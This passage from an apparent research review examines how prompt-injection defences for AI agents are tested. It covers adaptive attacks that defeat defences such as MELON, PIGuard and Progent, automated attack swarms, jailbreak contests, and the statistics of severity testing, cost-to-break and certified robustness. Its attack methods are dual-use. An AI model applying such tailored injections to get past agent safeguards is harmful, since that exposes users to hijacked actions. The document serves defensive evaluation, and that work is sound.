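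Knowing how the MELON defence works makes it easier to attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action must have come from the web page or email and not from the user. A search for attack texts that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model, by happening to find texts that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon produced texts designed to have different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

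The attacks, too, sometimes raised their scores in ways that didn't test the defence. Against StruQ, the learning attacker did this by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges combined a model, a task and sometimes a defence. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions while it read their text, and they beat every challenge.

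Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, for instance, only two or three in a thousand worked. Reporting the success rate per attempt would have made this combination look very robust, even though attackers broke it.

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. A developer who had run only the search would therefore have wrongly counted the other nine scenarios as safe.

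The 100% figure combines the efforts of everyone who tried a scenario, sometimes hundreds of people, while the search had a single run at each, so it does not show that a typical person attacks better than the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have improved a lot with several independent runs. Still, real attackers also work in large numbers.

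### Defences that held in 2026

By 2026 researchers knew that reviewers would ask about adaptive attacks, and several reported that their defences had withstood them. Their tests vary greatly in quality.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, such as a login token, in a chatbot's instructions and had an attacking program try to extract them. The program sent ten attacks per round and rewrote the best ones for the next round. The study covered nine configurations, including one with no defence.

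After 25 rounds, only the unprotected chatbot had leaked everything. The researchers then ran the attacks for up to 500 rounds. A filter on the user's messages failed in round 39, an instruction never to reveal credentials in round 49, and special markers around the user's text in round 84. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's held until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt held until round 277. The failures came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have seen little sign that the last two defences would fail.

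The two configurations with an output filter were the only ones that never leaked. This filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Deep and colleagues ran both three times for 500 rounds, and concluded that developers should enforce security in code and not rely on the model.

That conclusion is sensible, but their test hardly supports it. The filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact matches with the secret instructions, so the filter had already blocked nearly every reply that could have counted as a leak. If the chatbot had spelled out a password one letter at a time, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their discussion of future work. Their employer, Swept AI, sells this kind of testing.

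Another of their results suggests that defences relying on the model can work better together. Each of these defences had failed badly alone. With all the defences switched on except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30. The attacker had obtained fragments of the instructions but no complete secret.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences, using the most successful attack of each type for each defence. On one small model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and it reached 50% against some defences that had looked strong. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40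 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

They then proposed their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. Those averages would be consistent with seven and nine successes in 240 attempts, or six attacks on 40 cases. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and was run by the people who designed the defence.

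In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a filter of the same name for agents that browse the web, partly against an attacker that kept adapting. Whenever the attacker found a text that got past the filter, they added it to the filter's training, and the attacker had to find another. They report that WARD withstands adaptive attacks, even on websites unlike those used in training. There is some reason to expect this method to work better than training on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image research, only training with attacks optimised during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used. An outsider using a different kind of attack would therefore test WARD better. Such tests are still scarce for browsing agents, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

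A defence can also appear to survive because the new attack is weaker than the old one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes a defence called Tool-Guard. Attacks reworded to get past its checks never succeeded, but they were also less successful than the originals against the baseline used for comparison, so the rewording had probably weakened them. Two attacks that improved by trial and error did better than the originals, but still very rarely succeeded against Tool-Guard.

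The same thing may have happened when outsiders re-tested Progent, which blocks any action by an agent that its rules do not allow. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) wrote an attack intended to get that model to allow a harmful action by presenting it as routine and already approved.

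The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The new attack succeeded against Progent only 2.6% of the time. In simulated workplace chats, the new attack succeeded less than half as often as the standard one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and describe the result as one small test on a weak model. Their company builds products on the same design as Progent, so they had a reason to hope that it would withstand the attack.

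### AI agents that run the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues needed a large team, and other researchers can't easily repeat their work on each new defence. Researchers have begun using AI systems to do this work.

In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how well language-model agents could break defences for image classifiers. They gave the agents the paper and code for each defence and asked for altered images that would defeat it. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. A different agent broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written as student exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. The real defences seem to have held up more because their research code was untidy than because their designs were strong. These scores are old, and current models would probably do much better.

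In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically re-tests defences for agents. It starts with known injections. A language model then studies which ones worked, guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes a new injection. The system does this only six times per target and sees only the number of successes. They tested it on ten defences and five models.

On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspicious text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Attacks succeeded much less often against defences that restrict the agent's actions. The adaptive attack's success rate was 7.7% against Progent. Against DRIFT, which combines such restrictions with a language model that looks for injections, the rate rose from 2.6%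 to 6.4%.

The two re-tests of PIGuard show roughly how much the results depend on the attacker and the model. Nasr and colleagues broke it 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 queries and access to the filter's confidence scores. Ma and colleagues broke it only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader who saw only the second result might have concluded that PIGuard withstands adaptive attacks well.

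They also found that filters fail most when the user leaves decisions to the agent. An injected payment order looks out of place when the user has asked for a specific change of address, but it looks like any other item on the list when the user has said "do everything on my to-do list". On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on open-ended requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones. A developer could report a low attack success rate by testing only with precise requests.

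The strongest automated attacker so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned sixteen AI agents, in eight teams of two, to each of 100 scenarios. Each team starts with a different strategy. The agents post notes for their teammates and can see every team's best attempts, and together they can query the target up to 320 times. An attack succeeds if the target takes a particular action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. The action is deliberately harmless, so the target can't resist the attack just by recognising danger.

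Kurakin and colleagues tested models themselves, with external safeguards turned off, rather than published defences. When Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, ran the swarm, four of the seven targets withstood it in only one scenario out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon itself was the most robust target and withstood it in 66.

Changing only the attacking model made a big difference to these results. When the older Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, it broke Gemini 4 Argon in almost none of the scenarios within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, it broke the same target in 13 scenarios within the same limit. A developer who tests a new model with an older attacker may therefore get a near-perfect score that no longer holds once attackers use a newer model.

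Learning from one scenario to the next helped the attacker even more. Kurakin and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, and the target withstood the attacks in 35% of scenarios. When the attacking agents could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios, the target withstood them in 5%. Many tests start the attacker from scratch each time, as in the narrow claim about the soup assistant, so they don't measure the effect of this learning.

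The swarm performed much worse in a setting closer to a real product. Kurakin and colleagues ran it with a weaker attacking model against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's external safeguards on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with harmful goals. The swarm succeeded in six of them with 25 queries each, and a publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in two.

AI agents can invent attack methods as well as write individual attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that read the code of more than thirty earlier attack algorithms, then wrote and tested new ones. The agents developed their best algorithm on other models, yet it succeeded every time against a large version of MetaSecAlign, which the best earlier automated methods had not done. Most of the gains came from combining and tuning existing ideas. The researchers argue that such automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence.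 That seems reasonable for defences whose developers can allow white-box access, since the search then needs computing time more than expert labour.

Automated re-tests also show that fixed attacks can rank systems in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks and let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times. The original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.59% with Kimi K2, so Kimi K2 looked safer. After revision, they worked on 30.66% with Sonnet 5 and 95.41% with Kimi K2. Some of the increase must come from the extra attempts, but the limit was the same for both agents, so extra attempts don't explain why their order reversed.

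### What the record implies for the next defence

Zhan and colleagues broke all eight defences they attacked, and Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve. If these were 20 separate defences drawn at random from all those published, the calculation for a test with no successful attacks could also be used for this sample with no successful defences. It would give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of published defences that could hold the attack success rate below 50%. The best guess would be lower, so on these assumptions the next defence would probably fail too.

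But the defences were not independent. Nasr and colleagues sort their twelve into four types, which add instructions to the prompt, train the model, filter text or rely on a secret. If defences of the same type tend to fail for the same reason, the twelve are closer to four observations than to twelve. With four, the bound rises from 14% to about 53%. The record is therefore strong evidence that the next filter trained on known injections will fail, since the earlier ones all failed in much the same way, but weak evidence about a defence that works on a new principle.

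Researchers also did not choose their targets at random. Carlini and colleagues point out that academics rarely count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attacks therefore tend to cover a group of defences that share a flaw, and a researcher assembling such a group has good reason to leave out defences without it. Researchers who fail to break a defence usually have nothing to publish. The published record would look the same whether they had tried 20 defences and broken them all, or tried 40 and written about the 20 they broke.

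Practical obstacles further limit which defences get re-tested. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues picked 211 varied papers on image defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 to run. Selecting for working code may favour careful designers, whose defences might also be better, or simple defences that are easy to break, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

But selection probably doesn't explain most of the record. The twelve included well-known defences and a commercial product, Google's Model Armor, and the attacks usually beat them by a wide margin. Automated re-tests should help settle this, because a researcher can run the same attack on every available defence and publish all the results. Ma and colleagues did this with ten defences. Several filters did much worse than they had against fixed attacks, while most of the defences that restrict actions held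 up. The test was not fully independent, since team members had helped design three of the ten. But one of the three, PIGuard, did badly, so the team evidently didn't protect its own work.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, however it was worded, so they reasonably skipped a test whose result they already knew. But their record of breaking twelve defences out of twelve therefore excludes the defences most likely to have held, and a sceptic can't fairly extend it to them.

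Narisetty and colleagues suggest that such defences may differ in kind from filters and training. An attacker can get past a filter by finding a wording it does not detect, and there are endless ways to word a request. If a fixed rule limits which actions the agent may take, the attacker has to achieve their goal using only those actions. The results for Progent fit this idea, but it has faced only a few, fairly weak attacks so far, so it has been tested much less than the filters.

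The claims made for these defences are also narrower. An agent that is allowed to send email can still send the wrong email. A rule about actions would not have kept the stock cubes out of the soup summary, because the assistant was supposed to write a summary and the advertisement changed only its content. On four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL also caused the largest drop of any defence in the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that agents completed.

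## When a failed attack counts as evidence

Most attacks on Progent, the defence that blocks any action its rules do not allow, have failed so far. This could mean that Progent is strong or that the attacks were weak. To tell which is more likely, a tester has to know how often those attacks would have succeeded if Progent had a weakness.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this idea, which she calls severe testing. She took the term "severity" from Popper, who in her view never worked it out adequately. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo 2018) starts with a minimum requirement. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with a claim and had little chance of finding flaws in it, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Suppose a developer runs ten attacks on an assistant and reports only the ones that failed. She could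 have reported failed attacks on almost any assistant, so her report is not evidence that this one withstands attack.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) gives two conditions for good evidence. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give a worse result if the claim were false. If an old list of injections fails against a new assistant, the result agrees with the claim that the assistant is robust. But the list would probably have failed against a weak assistant too if its developer had trained it on similar lists.

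Mayo illustrates severity with her own weight. After a trip to Britain, three scales all show that she has gained at least four pounds. The scales also respond correctly when she picks up three one-pound books, and it would be an absurd coincidence if they were all right about the books but wrong about her. Laboratory scientists would call the books a positive control, a known case that shows whether an instrument can detect what it should. In a robustness test, the instrument is the attack, and the control is a system known to be breakable.

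How severe a test is depends partly on the claim being tested. Suppose 100 independent injections all fail. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of at least one success would have been 99.4%, so the assistant has passed a severe test of the claim that the rate is below 5%. If the rate were 1%, that chance would have been only 63%, so the same 100 attempts are a fairly weak test of the claim that the rate is below 1%.

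Calculating severity on Mayo's account requires the probability of the result if the claim is false, and *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that there is no general method for constructing that probability. "This assistant is not robust" could describe an assistant that obeys every injection or one that obeys a single sentence in a billion, and an attack is far more likely to expose the first. A tester can avoid this problem by naming the size of weakness she is looking for, as in the example with 5% and 1%. That works for random attempts, but when people invent attacks, no formula gives the probability that they will think of the right one, so the tester has to estimate it by seeing what those people can break.

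### How much a failed attack should change the odds

The power of an attack is the probability that it finds a weakness when there is one. Suppose 90% of defences of some kind are breakable, and an attack finds the break in 69% of those. The 69% comes from the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, where their search attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios that people had broken.

Out of 1,000 such defences, 900 are breakable. The attack breaks 621 of these and misses 279. Together with the 100 unbreakable defences, that leaves 379 survivors, of which about 74% are breakable. If the attack had 95% power, it would miss only 45 breakable defences, and about 31% of the 145 survivors would be breakable.

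The same calculation is shorter with odds:

$$\text{odds of breakable after a failed attack} = \text{odds before} \times (1-\text{power})$$

The odds that the defence is breakable start at 9 to 1. A failed attack with 69% power lowers them to about 2.8 to 1, while one with 10% power lowers them only to 8.1 to 1. To get the chance of a breakable defence below 5%, the developer would need a failed attack with about 99.4% power. Someone who started with even odds would need only 95%.

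The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A defence is either breakable or not, which makes sense only for a stated kind of attacker, budget and goal.
- The judge never counts a failed attack as a success.
- The new defence is like a random draw from a group in which 90% are breakable.
- The attack is as powerful against the new defence as it was where somebody measured its power.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. The 69% is a share of 29 scenarios, not of defences, and with so few scenarios the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The chance that a surviving defence is breakable would then range from 82% down to 57%. The 69% also leaves out any weaknesses the contestants missed, and the search attack would probably find fewer of those.

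A second failed attack helps if it would miss different weaknesses from the first. If two attacks each had 69% power and their misses were independent, the failure of both would lower the chance that the system is vulnerable from 90% to about 46%. Running the same program twice would lower it much less, because the program will mostly miss the same weaknesses again, so the tester would do better to have people make the second attack.

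### Whether to count other defences' failures

Mayo (2016), in *TragiComedy hour*, objects to the kind of reasoning that produced the 90%. She criticises researchers who imagine drawing a hypothesis from an urn in which half the hypotheses are true, and then give that hypothesis a 50% probability. She calls this a fallacy, because the percentage describes the urn and not the hypothesis. Nobody knows the true percentage, and a researcher can change it by describing the urn differently. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, add that such calculations distract people from the evidence.

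Choosing which other defences to compare an AI defence with is a serious problem. A sceptic will compare Progent with all published defences, most of which failed when re-tested, while its designers will compare it with the few that restrict an agent's actions, most of which held up.

A defence can also be probably robust even if no one has tested it well. Suppose only 20% of the defences in a group are breakable, and an attack with 10% power fails against one of them. The chance that this defence is breakable is 18%, which is lower than the 31% for a defence from the group where 90% are breakable that survived an attack with 95% power. But the weak attack only lowered the chance from 20% to 18%, so the tester learned almost nothing from it.

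If a company has to buy one of these two defences and trusts the figures for both groups, it should still choose the one with the 18% chance. So I would keep the calculation, though Mayo would throw it out. But a developer who publishes a test should report the power of her attack, because that is what her test contributed. Readers can then supply their own starting odds.

### Attacks on systems that should break

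The simplest positive control is to run the same attack on the model without the defence. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a web page or email containing an injection as they would have without the injection. They ran the same fixed attacks on the models before and after this training. On the AgentDojo tasks, attacks on Google's Gemma succeeded 39.5% of the time before the training and 1.0% after it, so the attacks could work and the training stopped nearly all of them.

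On another benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks on Gemma succeeded 1.0% of the time before the training and 0% after it. This result is almost no evidence that the training works, because there were hardly any successful attacks to prevent. The same benchmark was a useful test for a second model, Nemotron, because attacks on it succeeded 26.7% of the time before the training and 3.5% after it. A tester therefore needs a new baseline for each model.

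A baseline shows that an attack can break the undefended model, but not that it can find weaknesses that remain once the defence is added. A defence may disrupt the attacker's search without removing the weakness, as rounding pixels does.

Another check is to remove the attacker's limits. An attacker who may change every pixel as much as he likes can turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so he should succeed every time. If he doesn't, the attack is faulty. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) mentions such a failure as one of the few warning signs that readers of a paper can look for. With the soup assistant, the tester could let the attacker write the user's request as well as the page, so that the attacker could just ask for the word "Goldpot". If the test still reports no successes, the attack program or the judge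 is probably faulty. This check catches only gross errors, since even a poor attack should succeed without limits.

Testers can also start with an attack that has done well elsewhere. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks gradient-based attacks under identical conditions, because many published tests used unverified code or unequal amounts of computation. The ranking is a good guide to which attack to try first, but an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces.

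### Planted weaknesses

A tester can find out whether an attack can handle a particular defence by building a weakness into the defended system. Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test for image classifiers. A typical classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple final step turns the features into a label. The test replaces only the final step, so most of the defended classifier is unchanged.

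The tester makes many altered copies of one picture, some with changes well inside the permitted limit and others with changes right at the limit. She trains a new final step for the defence to tell the two groups apart, with the original picture in the mildly altered group, and skips the picture if the new step makes any mistakes. She now knows that a permitted change can flip the answer, because she has made such changes herself. She then runs the designers' own attack against this modified version. If the attack can't find any change that flips the answer, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

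The planted weakness must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The tester then tries about as many random changes as the attack did. If the random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show anything about the attack.

The test required attacks to find at least 95% of the planted weaknesses. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen defences from peer-reviewed papers failed this test.

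Two of those eleven defences had never been broken. Against the first, the original attack found only 4% of the planted weaknesses, because a programming error let part of the classifier keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, it found every planted weakness, and the real classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less. The second defence included a detector for altered pictures, which the original attack did not account for. A new attack that accounted for the detector lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

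Stronger attacks had already broken, or later broke, all thirteen defences, so every original evaluation was flawed. Eleven out of thirteen is therefore the share of flawed evaluations that the test caught, not the share of published evaluations that are weak. The test missed one because the defence's designers had run a sound attack with the wrong setting, which sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes instead of causing new ones. It missed the other because the planted weaknesses were too easy to find. Random changes found more than 75% of them.

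Improved attacks on four of the defences also failed the test, even though they broke the real defences. An attack that fails the test may still be useful when it succeeds, but its failures are poor evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false.

Their method doesn't carry over directly to language models, but a tester could do something similar with the soup assistant. She could train a copy, with all its defences on, to obey instructions that pretend to correct a mistake in the recipe, then ask her attackers to break it without telling them about the weakness. Even excellent attackers would fail if the copy obeyed only instructions containing a particular 20-digit number, so she should make several copies with weaknesses of varying difficulty. This would show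 roughly how small a weakness her attackers can find, although real weaknesses may be of a kind she never thought to plant.

### An attack that never got started

Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on their models, using PISmith, the program that learns by trial and error to write injections. PISmith improves by comparing the scores of its attempts, but against most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, so it had no differences to learn from.

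They left the failed runs out of their results and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They could have reported that an adaptive attacker had a success rate of zero.

*PISmith* (2026) gives a good reason for this caution. Against a model trained to resist injections, an attacker trained with a standard learning method scored near zero throughout and soon stopped exploring. PISmith's method, which keeps the attacker varying its attempts, improved steadily against the same model. A tester who had tried only the standard method would have wrongly attributed its failure to the model's resistance.

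Each attempt had some chance of working, so a stalled run is still evidence of robustness, though very weak. But nobody knows how often PISmith stalls against models that a better attack would break, so it's unclear how much a stalled run should raise the odds that a model is robust. Dhouib and colleagues might have learned more by adjusting PISmith, which they considered outside the scope of their paper, or by having a few people attack the models by hand. They also don't say which combinations stalled. If PISmith stalled even against the untrained Gemma, which often obeyed fixed injections, the problem was probably the attack.

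### The cost of breaking a system

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computation. Schechter (2002) takes the opposite view in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, writing that "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." He proposes measuring security by the cost to break, which he defines as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a weakness. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who only wants money.

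Schechter notes that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker using prompt injection can often do this, since one text may work on every assistant that reads it.

A developer can use rewards to estimate the cost of breaking a product. If she offers $500 for an attack on a competitor's product and someone sells her one, Schechter concludes that the cost to break it is at most $500, because a criminal could have bought the same attack. For her own product, she offers a reward for every new weakness and fixes each one until the reports stop. She can then claim that the cost to break it is at least the reward, since anyone who could have found a weakness for less would have done so for the profit.

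Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, gives an example in which a company's reward for reporting a weakness rises until someone claims it. The reward starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, and the company advertises that figure to its customers. Ozment points out that the unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also has to cover a tester's risk and the trouble of reporting. The company also won't hear about a weakness that is worth more to a criminal than the reward.

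Both of Schechter's bounds assume that people attack systems for money. In 2013 Yahoo was paying $12.50 per weakness, as a discount code for its own shop. Wheeler (2013) quotes the head of a security company who called such sums "a bad joke" but added that researchers also have motives other than money. Someone who spends 300 hours on an attack for her reputation may accept $500 for it but would never have sold it to a criminal at that price.

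A reward may also go unclaimed because people think the system is nearly unbreakable. Few will then spend a week trying to break it, even if a week would have been enough.

### Contests and expert trials

In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, Lie and Satyanarayanan propose using public challenges to measure how well systems withstand a determined attacker. AI companies and government institutes have since run many such challenges.

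In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. On average, each success took only about 30 attempts. In LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft helped to organise, more than 800 people submitted over 200,000 different attacks on an email assistant. Contests of this size test a claim far more severely than a list of old attacks does, although many of the entries are variations on the same few ideas.

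To test its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, Anthropic offered volunteers up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak. This is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, and nobody had succeeded. But this early version of the classifiers also refused many harmless requests, so people would not have wanted to use it.

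Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a week in February 2025. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The two trials tested different versions, so the second doesn't contradict the first, but it shows that a crowd of this kind can find a universal jailbreak when one exists.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it reported that this had taken about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, both for requests about biological misuse. These figures are more informative than a failed attack, because the experts succeeded both times. The result on the older model also serves as a positive control, since it shows that the experts could break a weaker system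 quickly. Seven hours is a big improvement, but a determined attacker can easily work on a jailbreak for a day.

### Hours without a break

When nobody breaks a system, the tester can set an upper limit on how often breaks would occur. Suppose they happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of effort. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. This is the hourly version of the bound for zero successes in $n$ attempts. After 3,000 hours without a break, the bound is one break per 1,000 hours. If an hour of an attacker's time costs $100, the expected cost of a break would be at least $100,000.

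People learn as they search, but the calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a break. A person's fortieth hour with a system is usually more likely to produce one than her first, because by then she knows which tricks the system resists and has ideas about why.

The 183 people in Anthropic's first trial spent about 16 hours each on average. Suppose breaking the system takes one skilled person 40 hours of continuous work. If nobody in the trial worked that long, nobody would have found the break, however many people took part. Yet a single attacker could break the system in a working week for $4,000, even though the bound implied a cost of at least $100,000.

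Learning also makes past survival a poor guide to the future. If the failure rate is constant, a system with an even chance of lasting the first 1,000 hours also has an even chance of lasting the next 1,000. If the rate grows in proportion to the hours already spent, its chance of lasting the next 1,000 is one in eight. In tests by Deep and colleagues, two defences failed after more than 200 rounds with almost no leaks, which fits a rising rate much better than a constant one.

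The rate can also fall because people try their best ideas first and then run out. A long period without a successful attack then shows mainly that this group has no ideas left, and a newcomer may have a different one. A tester should therefore report how many people took part, how long the most persistent person worked and whether participants shared what they learned, as well as the total hours.

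### Who turns up, and with what tools

The people who enter a contest are not a random sample of attackers. Some of the best stay out because they have well-paid jobs or already sell their attacks elsewhere, and many entrants try a few familiar tricks and leave. A thousand hours of failed attempts by beginners may be weaker evidence that a system is robust than ten hours by someone who has broken similar systems.

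The way attackers are paid affects who takes part. Suppose a skilled person earns $100 an hour and thinks that 40 hours of work would give her a 5% chance of winning $15,000. She can expect to win $750 for time worth $4,000, so she has little financial reason to enter. A prize mostly attracts people who enjoy the work, want to become known or overestimate their chances. Paying her by the hour would give her a financial reason to take part, and it would give the tester a record of her effort.

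A criminal might also value a successful attack far more than the organisers do. If he could steal $1 million by attacking an email assistant, he could afford to hire several experts for months. An unclaimed $15,000 prize is weak evidence that they would fail.

Automation makes old figures for effort unreliable, even when the system has not changed. An AI agent that could do those 40 hours of work for $40 would lower the cost of the break from $4,000 to $40. Better tools also find more breaks. The swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built found more when a newer model ran it. A developer who reports that experts needed seven hours should therefore give the date, name the AI tools they used, and repeat the trial when better tools come out.

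## Claims backed by proof or by system design

Better attack tools can make an expert trial out of date, but they cannot find an attack that a correct proof has ruled out. If the developer could prove that no text on a web page can make her assistant email a stranger, she could stop paying people to look for such text. The proof would cover even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot do.

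Researchers have tried two ways to back claims that AI systems withstand adaptive attackers. Some prove that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Others accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model and design the rest of the system so that doing so achieves little.

### Certificates for pictures

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a defined set can change the system's behaviour. Randomized smoothing is one way to get certificates for an image classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) strengthened its mathematical basis. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, labels each one and returns the most common label.

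Suppose the only possible labels are "cat" and "dog", and the classifier calls a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", where $p$ is more than half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer stays "cat" for every altered picture closer to the original than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above its centre, with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel.

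If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. For comparison, an attacker can move an image a distance of 1 by turning a single pixel from black to white, or by changing 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 255.

The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the classifier's votes on them cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose "cat" votes fastest as the cloud moves. Even for that classifier, the share of "cat" votes after a shift of distance $d$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$. In the example, this share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1, and 50% at 1.16.

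This calculation does not depend on who the attacker is. The attacker may have white-box access and unlimited computing power, and may use a method that has not been invented yet. The proof also requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it works for neural networks of any size.

One number in the formula, $p$, can't be calculated exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Sampling is sound here because the tester draws the noise and no attacker chooses it. If the network labels all of 1,000 sampled copies "cat", she can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.37.

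Each certificate covers one picture, and many pictures don't get one. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a moderate amount of noise, the classifier labelled 67% of them correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified out to a distance of 0.5. Certifying a distance of 3 required more noise, and the classifier then labelled 44% correctly, with 12% both correctly labelled and certified out to that distance.

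The certificate also does not cover changes that are large in pixels but trivial to a human viewer. Cropping a pirated boxing match, for example, moves it much further than 1.16, although viewers still see the same fight.

### Certificates for text

With text, the noise replaces or hides words at random, and the distance is the number of tokens that the attacker changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that flag harmful requests. On 50 such requests, a detector based on GPT-4o was guaranteed to keep its verdict if the attacker changed up to 2.02 tokens on average. In a second test, the requests were padded and the attacker could change only what came after the first ten tokens. The guarantee for a detector based on Llama-3-8B then covered changes to 6.41 tokens on average.

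Even these modest figures depend on a detector so sensitive that it flags a request if roughly one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose that threshold by testing the detector on ordinary requests. In a sample of their tests, raising the threshold to one copy in ten reduced the average certified distance to zero.

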